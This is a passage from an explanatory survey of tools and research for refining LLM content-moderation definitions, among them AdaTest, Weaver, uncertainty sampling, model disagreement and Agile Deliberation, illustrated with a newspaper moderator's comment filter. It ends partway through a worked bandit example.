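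Both studies measured the failures that participants found. The participants looked for comments that they already considered acceptable, and neither study recorded whether their idea of toxicity changed or became more precise.

AdaTest also showed that a repair can cause new errors. When Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a sentiment model to stop it treating neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Retesting revealed such errors, and further training rounds fixed them. At one software company, a team member spent about three hours repairing and retesting a detector of tasks in emails and meeting notes. Its F1 on two new datasets reached about 0.77, compared with about 0.66 after the team's earlier attempt to improve it with GPT-3. Adding a sentence to a prompt can also overcorrect, so old tests are worth rerunning after every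 edit.

### Testing a hunch

AdaTest gives the tester little control over what counts as a "similar" test. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) extended it into AdaTest++, which lets testers ask for particular tests. The team first watched six researchers who study algorithmic harms look for faults in a sentiment classifier. The researchers drew on weaknesses they already knew about and formed theories from the failures they saw. One noticed that the classifier rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that any happy opening would mislead it.

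The researchers turned the experts' strategies into five prompt templates with parts for the tester to fill in:

- a test of a chosen type or style that refers to a chosen feature
- a test that uses a particular phrase
- a test that follows a sentence pattern with a gap in it
- tests similar to ones the tester has selected
- a list of the different types of test in a domain

With the first template, the moderator could ask for a comment that is sarcastic and refers to a politician's voting record. AdaTest++ also added a "Not sure" option to "Pass" and "Fail", and moved tests marked "Not sure" to a separate folder so that testers could consider them together.

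Six industry practitioners then used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity-based bias in a commercial sentiment classifier, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot. They found 0.83 failures per minute on average, and 37% of the failures came directly from the templates. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the templates helped.

The "Not sure" folder is more relevant to specification than the failure count. Participants testing the sentiment classifier saved an average of 1.6 tests there, about 3% of all their saved tests. One was "She is a single mother who is working to support her children", which the classifier had labelled positive. The instructions didn't explain whether sentiment meant the writer's attitude or how pleasant the situation was. Participants testing the bot put an average of 6.3 tests in the folder, about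 13% of their total, including questions with no single right answer, such as whether iPhones are better than Android phones. Rastogi and colleagues treat these cases as gaps in the definition of the task. However, the participants' job was to find failures, so they had no particular reason to collect doubtful cases, and they didn't write the missing rules.

Being able to test a hunch also made it easy to look only for examples that confirmed it. One participant asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but did not check how the classifier handled unbiased sentences about them. Two others, who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic, didn't save the sums it got right. A moderator who asks only for vicious insults to politicians could make the same mistake and not find out how much fair criticism her filter removes.

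### Deciding what to test

AdaTest++ still relies largely on the tester's hunches. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Weaver, a tool for the earlier step of choosing topics to test. The tester enters a starting concept, such as "online toxicity", and Weaver queries a language model about it using 25 general relations, such as "is a type of" and "is motivated by". The answers become concepts in a map, and Weaver repeats the queries for them to build a second layer. For online toxicity, one branch leads to spreading misinformation, which someone thinking mainly about slurs might miss.

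The full map is too large to read through, so Weaver begins by recommending ten concepts. It looks for the set with the highest score:

score = sum of the distances between the concepts + α × sum of their relevance

A separate language model converts each concept into a list of numbers, and the distance between two concepts measures how different their lists are. To measure relevance, Weaver uses another model to score how natural it sounds to say that the concept often occurs in the context of the starting one. The constant α sets the weight of relevance relative to variety. Checking every possible set would take too long, so Weaver repeatedly drops the concept that contributes least until ten remain. In a map of personal attacks, "insults" and "name-calling" would lie close together, so Weaver would probably drop one of them and keep something more distant, such as publishing a person's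 address.

Across four tasks, the maps contained 91% of the concepts that people had listed independently. That is far above the 26% to 54% of human criteria that models recovered in RubricBench, but the two figures measure different things. A map can include many concepts, and naming "politicians" as a topic is much easier than deciding which insults to politicians to allow.

Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT identified people's stance on feminism and climate change, using Weaver for one topic and not the other. AdaTest suggested tests for both topics. The students spent 25 minutes testing and five more choosing concepts to test in future. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more concepts, covering 47.7% more clusters of related ideas. They found about 11 failures with or without Weaver.

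This study measured topics to test. Topics are closer to requirements than failures are, but participants didn't have to write a rule about any of them. The comparison also favours Weaver, because its users could choose a recommended concept with a click, while participants without it had to think of each concept and add it themselves. Yang and colleagues also defined the clusters using the same distance measure that Weaver uses to spread out its recommendations, so Weaver scored well on a measure it was designed for. Participants did say that the map gave them ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had.

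In a separate trial, a developer building a tool that explains code found the first recommendations too generic. They became much better once the developer narrowed the starting concept to the trouble novice programmers have understanding code for data visualisation. The developer had never stated that goal before, and so identified a requirement by choosing what to ask, before anyone ran a test.

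### Growing the tests and the prompt together

In all these tools, turning a failure into a better definition is a separate job. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, made it part of the same process. They had interviewed five practitioners who edited prompts constantly and usually judged each change by looking at a few outputs. One could arrange a proper human review only about once a month. Lee and Kahng's system therefore keeps every case the user has judged and reruns them all whenever the prompt changes. Each cycle has five steps:

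1. A language model reads the current prompt and writes inputs that are likely to be hard or ambiguous under it. The system shows how the classifier handles each one, and the user marks the answer correct or incorrect.
2. When an answer is incorrect, the user gives a reason, either by choosing one of two suggestions or by writing their own.
3. The model writes three similar inputs that share the feature named in the reason. The user marks these too, which shows whether the reason holds beyond the first case.
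4. The model proposes a change to the prompt, based on the failure, the reason and the new marks. The user can accept, edit or reject it.
5. The system adds the new cases to the test set and runs the revised prompt on the whole set, with old and new answers side by side. Another model gives each new answer a provisional mark, using the user's earlier marks as examples, and the user can overrule it.

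For the comment filter, a cycle might begin with the comment "The transport secretary couldn't run a bath, let alone a railway." The filter removes it, and the moderator marks the removal as incorrect. She rejects the suggested reason, that jokes are harmless, because many cruel comments are jokes. She writes "Mocking politicians is allowed" instead.

The system comes back with three more comments, all of which the filter removes:

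- "The mayor has the planning skills of a goldfish."
- "The chancellor is as ugly as her budget."
- "The head of Northgate School couldn't organise a raffle."

She wants the first to stay up. The second mocks a politician, so her reason would allow it, but she realizes she doesn't want remarks about people's looks. The third makes her consider whether a head teacher counts as a politician. A head teacher runs a public institution but never stood for election, and she decides to protect people in that position. She changes her reason to "Allow mockery of how elected politicians do their job, but not of their appearance." The model adds a sentence saying this to the prompt, and she accepts it.

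The filter then runs on the old cases again. Last week she agreed with it when it removed "The finance minister is a coward and a liar." With the new prompt, the filter keeps that comment. Either her new rule is too broad or she has changed her mind (the criteria drift that EvalGen's users showed), and she has to choose between editing the rule and changing the old mark. If she had only edited the prompt and glanced at a few comments, she might never have noticed the conflict.

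### What changed for sixteen people

Lee and Kahng tested the system with 16 people recruited through South Korean university mailing lists. The participants knew the basics of machine learning and often used chatbots. Each wrote two moderation prompts, one for a campus forum and one for restaurant reviews, in up to ten minutes each. The prompts were meant to allow criticism and remove personal attacks, slurs and serious unverified allegations, but participants had to set the exact boundary themselves.

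For one prompt they used the full system. For the other they used a version with the same prompt editor, history and table of tests, but they had to write every new test and every change to the prompt themselves. Both versions began with the same three tests. After each task, participants labelled 20 real comments from the same kind of website as acceptable or problematic. These were held-out labels, and eight of the comments were borderline. The averages and counts were:

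| Measure | Editor only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the final prompt | 81.2 | 111.1 |
| Policy statements in the prompt | 3.00 | 3.31 |
| Prompts with an explicit exception or constraint | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Prompts with a concrete example | 2 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Versions of the prompt saved | 3.88 | 4.31 |
| Cases in the test set | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Answers that differed from the starting prompt's, out of 20 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
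| F1 on the 20 real comments | 0.56 | 0.69 |

This is the only one of these user studies to measure both what people wrote and how well it worked. The differences in length, test-set size and F1 were statistically significant, but those in policy statements, versions and changed answers were not. So participants with the full system wrote about as many rules as before but more often stated a rule's limits or gave an example of it, which are details the moderator's definition lacks.

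The tests were also harder for the classifier. Participants marked its answer as incorrect at least once for 51.9% of the tests they added with the full system, compared with 26.7% of those they added with the editor alone. Four people using only the editor finished with a prompt that gave the same 20 answers as their starting prompt, while everyone using the full system finished with a prompt that changed at least one answer.

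The F1 result is encouraging, but it comes from only 20 comments per person. If a participant considered seven comments problematic and the filter flagged seven, five of them correctly, F1 would be 0.71. If the filter caught one more problematic comment with no new false alarm, F1 would rise to 0.80. Participants also labelled the comments after the session, as they did in *Prompting in the Dark*, so the model's suggested reasons and wording may have shifted their labels towards those the model would give.

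The study also can't show which part of the system helped, because the editor-only version lacked all three of the generated tests, the similar cases and the proposed edits. Lee and Kahng partly addressed this with simulations that replaced the user with fixed sets of rules, such as one that prohibited all profanity and one that allowed harsh language but not threats. After one cycle, accuracy on the real comments rose from 0.403 to 0.502 with the full process, but only to 0.428 without the reason and the similar cases. This supports asking people why an answer is wrong before changing the prompt.

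In the same simulations, the prompts improved over repeated cycles but remained poor filters. Accuracy had levelled off at about 0.59 after eight cycles, compared with 0.50 for random guessing between two labels, even though the simulated users never changed their minds or got tired. Some of the errors may lie in the labels, since the rules relied on a model that sorted comments into categories with 89% accuracy. The classifier was also a small, cheap model, and a current one would probably follow the finished prompts better.

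Participants liked the system more than the plain editor and felt that it made their policy clearer. However, one found it hard to mark ambiguous cases when the only choices were "Correct" and "Incorrect". AdaTest++ addresses this problem with a "Not sure" button, and it is odd that this system lacks one, since its purpose is to find unclear cases. Another participant found the generated comments too similar.

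### Too many tests of the same thing

A general weakness of having a language model propose tests is that the tests can be too similar. AdaTest writes new tests by imitating those that failed, so the first failure someone finds can easily determine the next 20. Lee and Kahng tell the model not to widen the scope when it writes similar cases, which is sensible for checking one reason but fills the test set with variations on one problem.

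Suppose the moderator runs three cycles, and every failure she picks involves a politician. She started with three tests and added four per cycle, so 12 of her 15 tests are now about politicians. A prompt that gets those 12 right and the other three wrong scores 80%, even though the filter might be letting threats through.

People also leave gaps in the tests. In the Weaver study, participants without the tool kept refining the kinds of idea they had already covered instead of finding new ones. Weaver's varied topic recommendations helped, but participants who used them rarely considered women in science and technology, a topic the others did explore. Yang and colleagues suspect that the recommendations anchored the Weaver users. A simple precaution is to write down a few topics before opening any tool and to start at least one cycle from each.

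### Tests that nobody would write

A model's invented comments may also differ from what readers post. They are usually neatly written and presented without the surrounding thread, while real comments contain misspellings, private jokes and replies that make sense only beneath the comment they answer. For example, the meaning of "You obviously didn't read past the headline, as usual" depends on what the other person wrote and how often the two have argued before.

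The AdaTest study of political comments suggests that testers don't reliably notice when a test is unrealistic. Participants tested opinions from their own side and, by role-playing, from the other side. Ribeiro and Lundberg then asked six other people whether they could imagine posting the comments attributed to their own side, all of which the testers had approved as plausible. These six accepted comments from testers who shared their politics about twice as often as comments from testers who were role-playing. A moderator faces a similar problem when she judges whether a comment sounds like something a teenage football fan would write.

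Even realistic tests are a poor guide to how often the filter fails in practice. In Lee and Kahng's simulations, 63.5% of the inputs written to be hard produced a wrong answer, compared with 3.1% of those written to be typical. The failure rate in a test set therefore depends mostly on how the tests were written. To estimate the error rate on her site, the moderator needs a random sample of its comments.

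Another option is to search for real examples instead of inventing them. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that does this for images. The user describes a group of images in words, and AdaVision retrieves matching ones from LAION-5B, a huge public collection, for the user to label. The moderator could search her archive for sarcastic remarks about ministers in the same way. She would get real comments and their surrounding threads, but only the kinds of comments that people had already posted. Invented tests remain useful for an election that hasn't happened yet, or for a new site with no archive.

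### Keeping the cases as the specification

The moderator may not need to turn her growing collection of decided cases into rules. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system that labels new posts by comparing them directly with past cases. It was built at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company behind the RedNote app. A model first reduces each new post to a short structured description that keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word. CaseLaw then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of past decisions, discards any that are not similar enough, and applies the most common label among the rest. If none are similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer.

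When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases without changing the models or prompts. To test this, Lu and colleagues had experts sort 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women into four levels of risk, and set aside 5,000 of the posts as a test set. A revised policy with new exemptions changed the labels of a fifth of the 50,000. Averaged across the four levels, CaseLaw's precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9% and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned model fell from about 77% on both measures to about 65%. A model that used the written policy alone scored about 50% before the change and 46% after it.

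The comparison with the written policy makes CaseLaw look better than it would without its library of 40,000 expert decisions. CaseLaw also requires relabelling when the policy changes. If the moderator decides to protect head teachers, she must find every past case about one and check its label, whereas a written rule needs one new sentence. CaseLaw stores a reason with each case but doesn't use the reasons in the vote, so a reader who asks why a comment disappeared would get a list of similar comments.

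A newspaper with a few dozen decided cases couldn't run its filter this way. It could instead put some of them into the prompt as examples, but the choice of examples matters. Wu and colleagues found that six random examples per category worked worse than a definition alone. Lu and colleagues advise keeping the cases in a library distinct from one another, because a group of near-copies can outvote the other cases and repeat the same labelling mistake. The moderator's tests about the transport secretary, the mayor and the chancellor are close to being such a group. They helped work out one rule, but as a library they would give that one decision several votes.

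## How systems find cases near the boundary

A moderator may have 100,000 old comments but be willing to judge only 30. If she picks them at random, most will be plainly harmless or plainly abusive, and she will learn little about her definition. Several methods aim to give her comments that could go either way instead. Some search the archive for comments that look hard to classify, and others generate new ones.

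### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave uncertainty sampling its name. The classifier assigns each item a probability of being in scope, and the system shows a moderator the item whose probability is closest to 0.5. If three comments have probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.10, the moderator judges the one with 0.55. The system retrains the classifier on her answer, recalculates the probabilities and picks another item. On a set of newswire stories, Lewis and Gale cut the number of texts that needed labels by as much as 500-fold.

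*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a more typical example, in which a classifier had to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 0.810 with uncertainty sampling and 0.730 with random choice. Here the method saves labelling time for a person who already knows which messages are about hockey. It can help a moderator discover what she thinks only if the items that are hard for the classifier are also the ones her definition leaves open.

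The figure of 0.5 is also right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If leaving an attack up is five times as bad as removing a harmless comment, then for a comment with probability p of being an attack, the expected harm is 5p if it stays up and 1 − p if it is removed. These are equal when p = 1/6, so the filter should remove anything above about 0.17, and its borderline comments are the ones near that value.

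### When the probabilities are wrong

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are in scope. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, warn that poor calibration can lead uncertainty sampling to choose the wrong items, and that neural networks are usually poorly calibrated. They suggest starting with the items whose probabilities are likely to be furthest off.

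A system that uses a prompted language model can judge how close a case is to the boundary from the probability the model assigns to a label such as "remove", or it can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. It isn't obvious which to use. If the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the reasoning usually determines the label, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 even when the case is doubtful.

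In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) rejected uncertainty sampling because a prompted image classifier can be confident about images that people find ambiguous and unsure about images that people find easy. Their system instead uses a language model to identify the kinds of image that the written definition leaves unclear, then retrieves real examples.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, measured how misleading the probabilities can be. The study used 142,658 public comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic, and a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When the model scored a comment from ordinary traffic at 0.97, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic. A score of 0.5 corresponded to about 24% of raters. Sampling near 0.5 would therefore find many comments that most raters did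 not call toxic, and it would miss "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which the model scored at 0.96 but only 59% of raters called toxic.

Yadav also tested whether the model was less certain about the quarter of comments that divided raters the most. Given one comment from that quarter and one from the rest, the model was less certain about the contested one 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On a smaller sample of 435 comments, the commercial model scored 56% and a general open-weight language model 58%. Perspective, the toxicity classifier from the AdaTest study, scored 75%, and a version of Detoxify, another specialist classifier, scored 77%. Both had the advantage of having trained on comments from the same collection.

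Yadav improved the commercial model's results on the full set by asking it six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity, and measuring how undecided the six answers were on average. This picked out the contested comment 75% of the time. Three questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person did so only 52% of the time, as did the original six on a separate collection of hate speech. The questions have to match what people disagree about, which is a problem for a moderator who is using the method to find that out.

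Stronger models may do better. Yadav tested 14 leading models of 2026 on 56 comments. The average gap between stated probability and outcome ranged from 0.05 for the best model to 0.19 for the worst, compared with 0.155 for the commercial model. The sample was tiny, and Yadav did not check whether the leading models were less confident about comments that people disagree on.

The commercial model's scores were still useful for finding comments that were risky to handle automatically. When Yadav weighted missed toxicity five times as heavily as a wrongful removal, sending the comments nearest 0.5 to a human reduced the weighted error more than sending the ones with the most undecided answers. This was largely a coincidence, because a score of 0.5 corresponded to about a 24% chance of toxicity, close to the 17% at which keeping and removing a comment have the same expected weighted error. The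 comments that are risky to handle automatically may therefore overlap little with those that raise a question of policy.

### An ambiguous item or a weak model?

Even a perfectly honest probability of 0.5 has two possible explanations. Readers may be evenly split about the comment, or they may all agree while the model has no idea. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express the difference with an equation in which q is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's:

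total uncertainty = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy of q, measures how divided the right answers are. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Suppose a comment has p = 0.5. If readers are split evenly, the model's distribution is exactly right, so H(q) is 1 bit and the divergence is 0. If every reader would remove the comment, H(q) is 0 and the model's error accounts for a divergence of 1 bit. The total is 1 bit in both cases, and Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation from p alone can distinguish such cases.

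They then tested existing uncertainty measures on questions with several correct answers, such as naming one princess in *Frozen*, and found that the measures were little better than chance at showing how far the model was from the truth. They deliberately left out questions that a clarification would settle, and a gap in a moderator's definition is more like those questions. The proof still applies, though, because it requires only two situations that produce the same prediction.

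Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, included underspecified questions, such as what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, where both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are reasonable answers. Uncertainty predicted errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. It was also a poor way to identify which questions were ambiguous. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, six uncertainty measures distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones 54% to 55% of the time in paired comparisons, while simple classifiers using the model's internal activity did so 71% to 73% of the time. The internal activity evidently contained some information about ambiguity that the uncertainty scores did not reflect.

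Newer measures may detect more of the ambiguity in an input. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes ShaQ, which traces uncertainty to specific parts of the input. On two collections of ambiguous texts, ShaQ separated ambiguous from clear inputs better than the earlier methods it was compared with. Identifying the doubtful phrase would also help a moderator see what to decide. But all this evidence comes from question answering and similar tasks, and none of the studies involved applying a house rule.

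### Disagreement between models

A system can give the same definition to several models and look for items they label differently, rather than rely on one model's confidence. An earlier system, Revolt (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), did this with crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks. It treated their disagreements as a sign that the concept was unclear and grouped the disputed items so that the person who commissioned the labels could decide on each group afterwards.

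He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, took up the idea to help two education experts revise a codebook for tutoring sessions. The codebook has 29 labels for what a tutor is doing, such as giving a hint, and a further label for none of these. Six models from different companies labelled each utterance, and the researchers scored the disagreement with normalised vote entropy:

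D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here p_c is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. The score is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. For a 3-2-1 split among six models, the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the top of the fraction is 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459. The bottom is log₂ 6 = 2.585, so D is about 0.56. Other splits give:

| Votes of six models | D |
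|---|---|
| 6-0 | 0 |
| 5-1 | 0.25 |
| 4-2 | 0.36 |
| 3-3 | 0.39 |
| 3-2-1 | 0.56 |
| 2-2-2 | 0.61 |
| 1-1-1-1-1-1 | 1 |

With only two labels, the highest possible score is 0.39, which comes from a 3-3 split. A moderator whose filter has only the labels "keep" and "remove" would find no borderline comments if she used a cut-off of 0.5 from a project with 30 labels. She should instead rank her comments by score and start with the highest.

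To check whether disagreement between models marks difficult cases, He and colleagues had three models label 825 utterances that the experts had already labelled, then compared the majority vote with the experts' label. Accuracy fell as disagreement rose. Part of that fall is inevitable, because at most one model can be right when all three give different labels. But this doesn't explain the drop in accuracy between full agreement and a 2-1 split.

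A comparison across labels supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues averaged the six models' disagreement for each label over 6,595 utterances, then scored the models on 4,032 other utterances that experts had labelled. With the original codebook, F1 was 0.66 for the ten labels with the least disagreement, 0.55 for the middle ten and 0.30 for the ten with the most. Disagreement can be calculated without expert labels, and it predicted where the models would do badly on new utterances.

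A system can do badly and still have a rule. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, come closer to addressing whether systems have rules. They had 13 models and three human coders (themselves) label 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies, choosing between two labels in each study. They measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share choosing one of the labels, so an even split scores 0.5. In the seven studies where the coders agreed best, the models' average score was 0.075 for texts on which the coders were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that split them. A text scores roughly 0.25 when two of the 13 models dissent. The other seven studies showed almost the same contrast.

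Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one unclear codebook, with firmer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, and had the same texts labelled again. Agreement among the three coders, corrected for chance, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the coders. Much of the disagreement must therefore have come from the codebook. But the coders had written the new rules and seen the texts before, so a new team might improve less.

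In a study by He and colleagues, using different models produced more variety than asking one model to play the part of each expert, which changed its answers little. Versions of the same model agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.68 to 0.90, while different models playing the same expert agreed at 0.48 to 0.64. Weak models, however, can disagree for reasons other than a gap in the codebook. Two small models in the study by Nakamura and colleagues agreed less with the coders after the codebook became clearer, probably because it also became longer. A panel that included them would keep flagging texts after the gap had been closed. Nakamura and colleagues advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other.

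A harder problem arises when all the models follow common usage but the moderator's rule differs from it. If all six remove "The finance minister is a coward and a liar", the comment scores 0 and she never sees it, even if her paper has always printed remarks like it. To catch such cases, she could read a few randomly chosen comments on which the models agreed.

### Choosing a varied set

The 30 comments with the most disagreement could easily all show the same problem. He and colleagues avoided this with a greedy rule, which makes the best available choice at each step. For each label, they gathered the utterances that at least one model had given that label. They then repeatedly added the utterance with the most competing labels not yet represented, breaking ties by higher disagreement, until they had ten.

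Say that the moderator's filter also gives a reason for each removal, and that she wants to examine the label "insult". Four comments have received these votes:

| Comment | Votes | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | insult 3, keep 3 | 0.39 |
| B | insult 3, keep 2, threat 1 | 0.56 |
| C | insult 2, keep 2, threat 2 | 0.61 |
| D | insult 5, slur 1 | 0.25 |

B and C each add two competing labels, and the tie is broken in favor of C. After that, A and B add nothing new, so the rule picks D. D has the least disagreement of the comments, but it concerns the boundary between insults and slurs. Ranking by disagreement alone would have picked B instead.

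With a keep-or-remove filter, the rule stops helping after one pick because there is only one competing label. She would have to get variety from the content instead, for example by grouping the disputed comments by topic and taking a few from each group.

### Making up borderline items

If an archive contains no comment that tests a particular point, an algorithm can construct one. In theory this is very efficient, because the algorithm can place each question exactly at its estimate of the boundary.

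In 1992 Baum and Lang tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten characters, using images that an algorithm generated and people labelled. Settles recounts that many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical one as a blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People labelled the images very inconsistently, and the attempt failed. To avoid this problem, systems usually choose from a pool of real items, as uncertainty sampling normally does.

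Angluin and colleagues explored letting people answer "I don't know" as another response. In one version of their theory, the finished classifier may give such items any label. That is sensible for digits, since nobody will ever write such a blurred shape on an envelope. It is less suitable for comments, because a reader may well post something halfway between criticism and insult, and the filter will have to keep or remove it.

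Language models write readable sentences, so their invented comments rarely resemble the blur. But a readable comment may still have no answer worth recording. The moderator might puzzle over "The minister's speech was rather thin, like the minister" and decide differently on different days. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues add that a language model asked for borderline images may overlook a user's particular preferences or describe things that don't exist, so their system retrieves real images.

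Contrast sets consist of real items with small edits that usually change the correct label. Gardner and colleagues proposed them in 2020 in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asking the makers of ten language datasets to edit test items by hand. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. The moderator, who allows mockery of politicians' work but not of their looks, could pair "The chancellor's budget is ugly" with "The chancellor is ugly". A filter that treats both the same is probably reacting to the word "ugly" rather than applying her rule.

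The writer of such a pair has to know both labels already, so contrast sets mainly test whether the classifier follows a decision someone has made. Writing the pair can still expose a gap, because when she looks for the smallest edit that makes an acceptable comment unacceptable, she may reach "The chancellor's budget looks as tired as she does" and realise she can't say which label it should get.

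### Why a case is hard

All these methods produce a list of hard cases, but only some of the cases point to a missing requirement. For example, a panel of models might disagree about three comments.

- "The independent candidate for mayor has never had an original thought."
- "Just like your brother."
- "The mayor has a face like a dropped pie."

The moderator's rule covers elected politicians, and a candidate hasn't been elected. Her definition doesn't address people standing for office, so she has to decide whether they count, or write the decision down if she has already made it. This is the only one of the three cases that requires a new rule about what an attack is.

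The remark about the brother could be a compliment or an insult, depending on the comment it answers. No definition of "personal attack" would settle it, but showing the filter the rest of the thread probably would. He et al. had similar cases in their tutoring transcripts, some of which had swapped the tutor and the pupil. The resulting disagreement came from the transcripts, so an expert would have been wrong to rewrite the codebook to explain it.

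Her definition already covers the "dropped pie" idiom, because it forbids mocking a politician's appearance. A model that doesn't know the idiom may read it as a comment on the mayor's mood. She could use a stronger model or add the phrase as an example.

Uncertainty and disagreement can be high in all three cases, so a person has to tell them apart. The moderator can choose a label and then point to the words in her definition that justify it. If she can do this, the model made the mistake. If she wants to see the thread before answering, the item lacks information. If she has the whole thread and still can't find the words, the definition has a gap. It also helps to hide the models' labels until she has answered, since a confident wrong answer might lead her to read something into the definition that isn't there.

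### Borderline scores and ordinary traffic

Borderline cases, like invented tests, are a poor guide to the filter's overall error rate. Suppose a site gets 1,000 comments a day, of which 50 are borderline. The filter gets 30 of those right (60%) and 931 of the other 950 (98%), for a total of 961. After the moderator revises her prompt, it gets 40 of the borderline comments right (80%) but only 912 of the others (96%), for a total of 952. The filter now does better on borderline comments but makes nine more mistakes a day overall.

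Conversely, her score may stay flat while the filter gets better if the system picks new borderline cases after every revision, because it will keep finding the hardest ones that remain.

She also can't assume that a classifier will do at least as well on ordinary cases as on borderline ones. The probabilities from Yadav's commercial model differed from the share of raters who called a comment toxic by an average of 0.25 on the full set, which contained extra contested comments, and 0.33 on a random sample of ordinary ones. The model exaggerated the toxicity of ordinary comments, so a test made up mostly of contested comments would have understated the problem.

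Nakamura and colleagues recommend labelling a small random sample first, to see how often the codebook gives a clear answer, and then turning to the disputed texts. The moderator can also combine a borderline sample with a random one if she knows what share of her traffic each group represents. For example, she might label the 50 borderline comments, whose group makes up 5% of traffic, and a random 100 of the rest. If the filter is right on 80% of the borderline comments and 96% of the others, her estimate of its accuracy for the whole site is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.96, or about 95%. Pooling the 150 labels without weighting them would give 91%.

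## Refining a definition by labelling borderline examples

After a person decides how to label borderline cases, a person or a system still has to use those decisions to improve the definition. Agile Deliberation, the image system by Wang and colleagues that retrieves real images instead of generating them, covers the whole process, from the name of a concept to a written definition that a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) can use as a classifier.

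### How professionals do it

Before building anything, Wang and colleagues read 20 definitions that professional content moderators had written in their normal work, and the discussions behind them. The moderators usually began by splitting up compound ideas. For "before-and-after transformations for achievements", they defined the before-and-after layout and the achievement separately. Then they listed what belonged and what didn't. Their definition of "beautiful images" included city parks but excluded industrial factories. Finally, they looked for images that the lists didn't settle, such as an industrial site that had become a park.

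The researchers also spent an hour with each of five moderators, who defined a new concept while thinking aloud and then answered questions. The moderators found the lists fairly easy but struggled to find borderline images. Similarity search returned pictures that resembled a known example but weren't borderline. Language models could suggest search terms, but these barely reflected the cropped, blurred or cluttered images in real collections. The moderators mostly ended up searching by hand.

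### A first definition

Agile Deliberation copies both stages. In the scoping stage, the user types a name and a short description, and a language model splits the concept into at most three parts if it is compound. The model then proposes categories, each with sample images, and the user marks each category as in scope or out of scope, or discards it. For "healthy food", one definition at the end of this stage was roughly:

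| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Healthy dishes, such as salads, grain bowls, or grilled fish with vegetables | Processed food, such as pizza, mayonnaise or whipped cream |
| Healthy drinks, such as smoothies and fresh juice | Farming scenes, raw ingredients and uncooked meat |
| | Scenes where food isn't the main subject, such as grocery shopping |

An image is in scope if it fits at least one included category and no excluded one. The model also suggests categories just outside the concept, in case the user's initial idea was too narrow. For example, it might suggest yoga mats to someone who asks for health supplements in images promoting wellness.

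These are proposed criteria like those EvalGen offers, except that the user sees pictures before deciding. The included and excluded categories can still conflict. For example, a salad with mayonnaise fits an included category and arguably an excluded one, and a user who approved both lists may never have thought about dressing.

### Five pictures and one question

In the second stage, the system looks for such gaps. A language model reads the definition and writes search queries for images that the definition may not clearly include or exclude, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings" or "sweet fruit juice". Each query retrieves about 50 to 100 images. The system removes near-duplicates and clusters the rest by appearance using dictionary learning, which describes each image as a mixture of a few recurring visual patterns. Images with similar mixtures go in the same cluster, so one cluster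 might contain salads with white dressing and another might contain glasses of juice.

There are more clusters than a person has time for. Wang and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to play the slot machine that pays best but can only find out which it is by trying them. Their rule picks the cluster m with the highest value of

μ̂(m) + β × √(log t / n(m))

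Here t is the number of the current round, n(m) is the number of times the user has seen the cluster, and β sets how much the rule favours clusters the user has seldom seen. The term μ̂(m) is the cluster's average usefulness so far, measured for example by how many classifier errors it helped to correct. The whole expression is an upper confidence bound, an optimistic guess at how useful the cluster might be.

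Suppose it is round five and β is 0.5. The user has seen the salads three times, with an average usefulness of 0.6, and the juices once, with a usefulness of 0.4.

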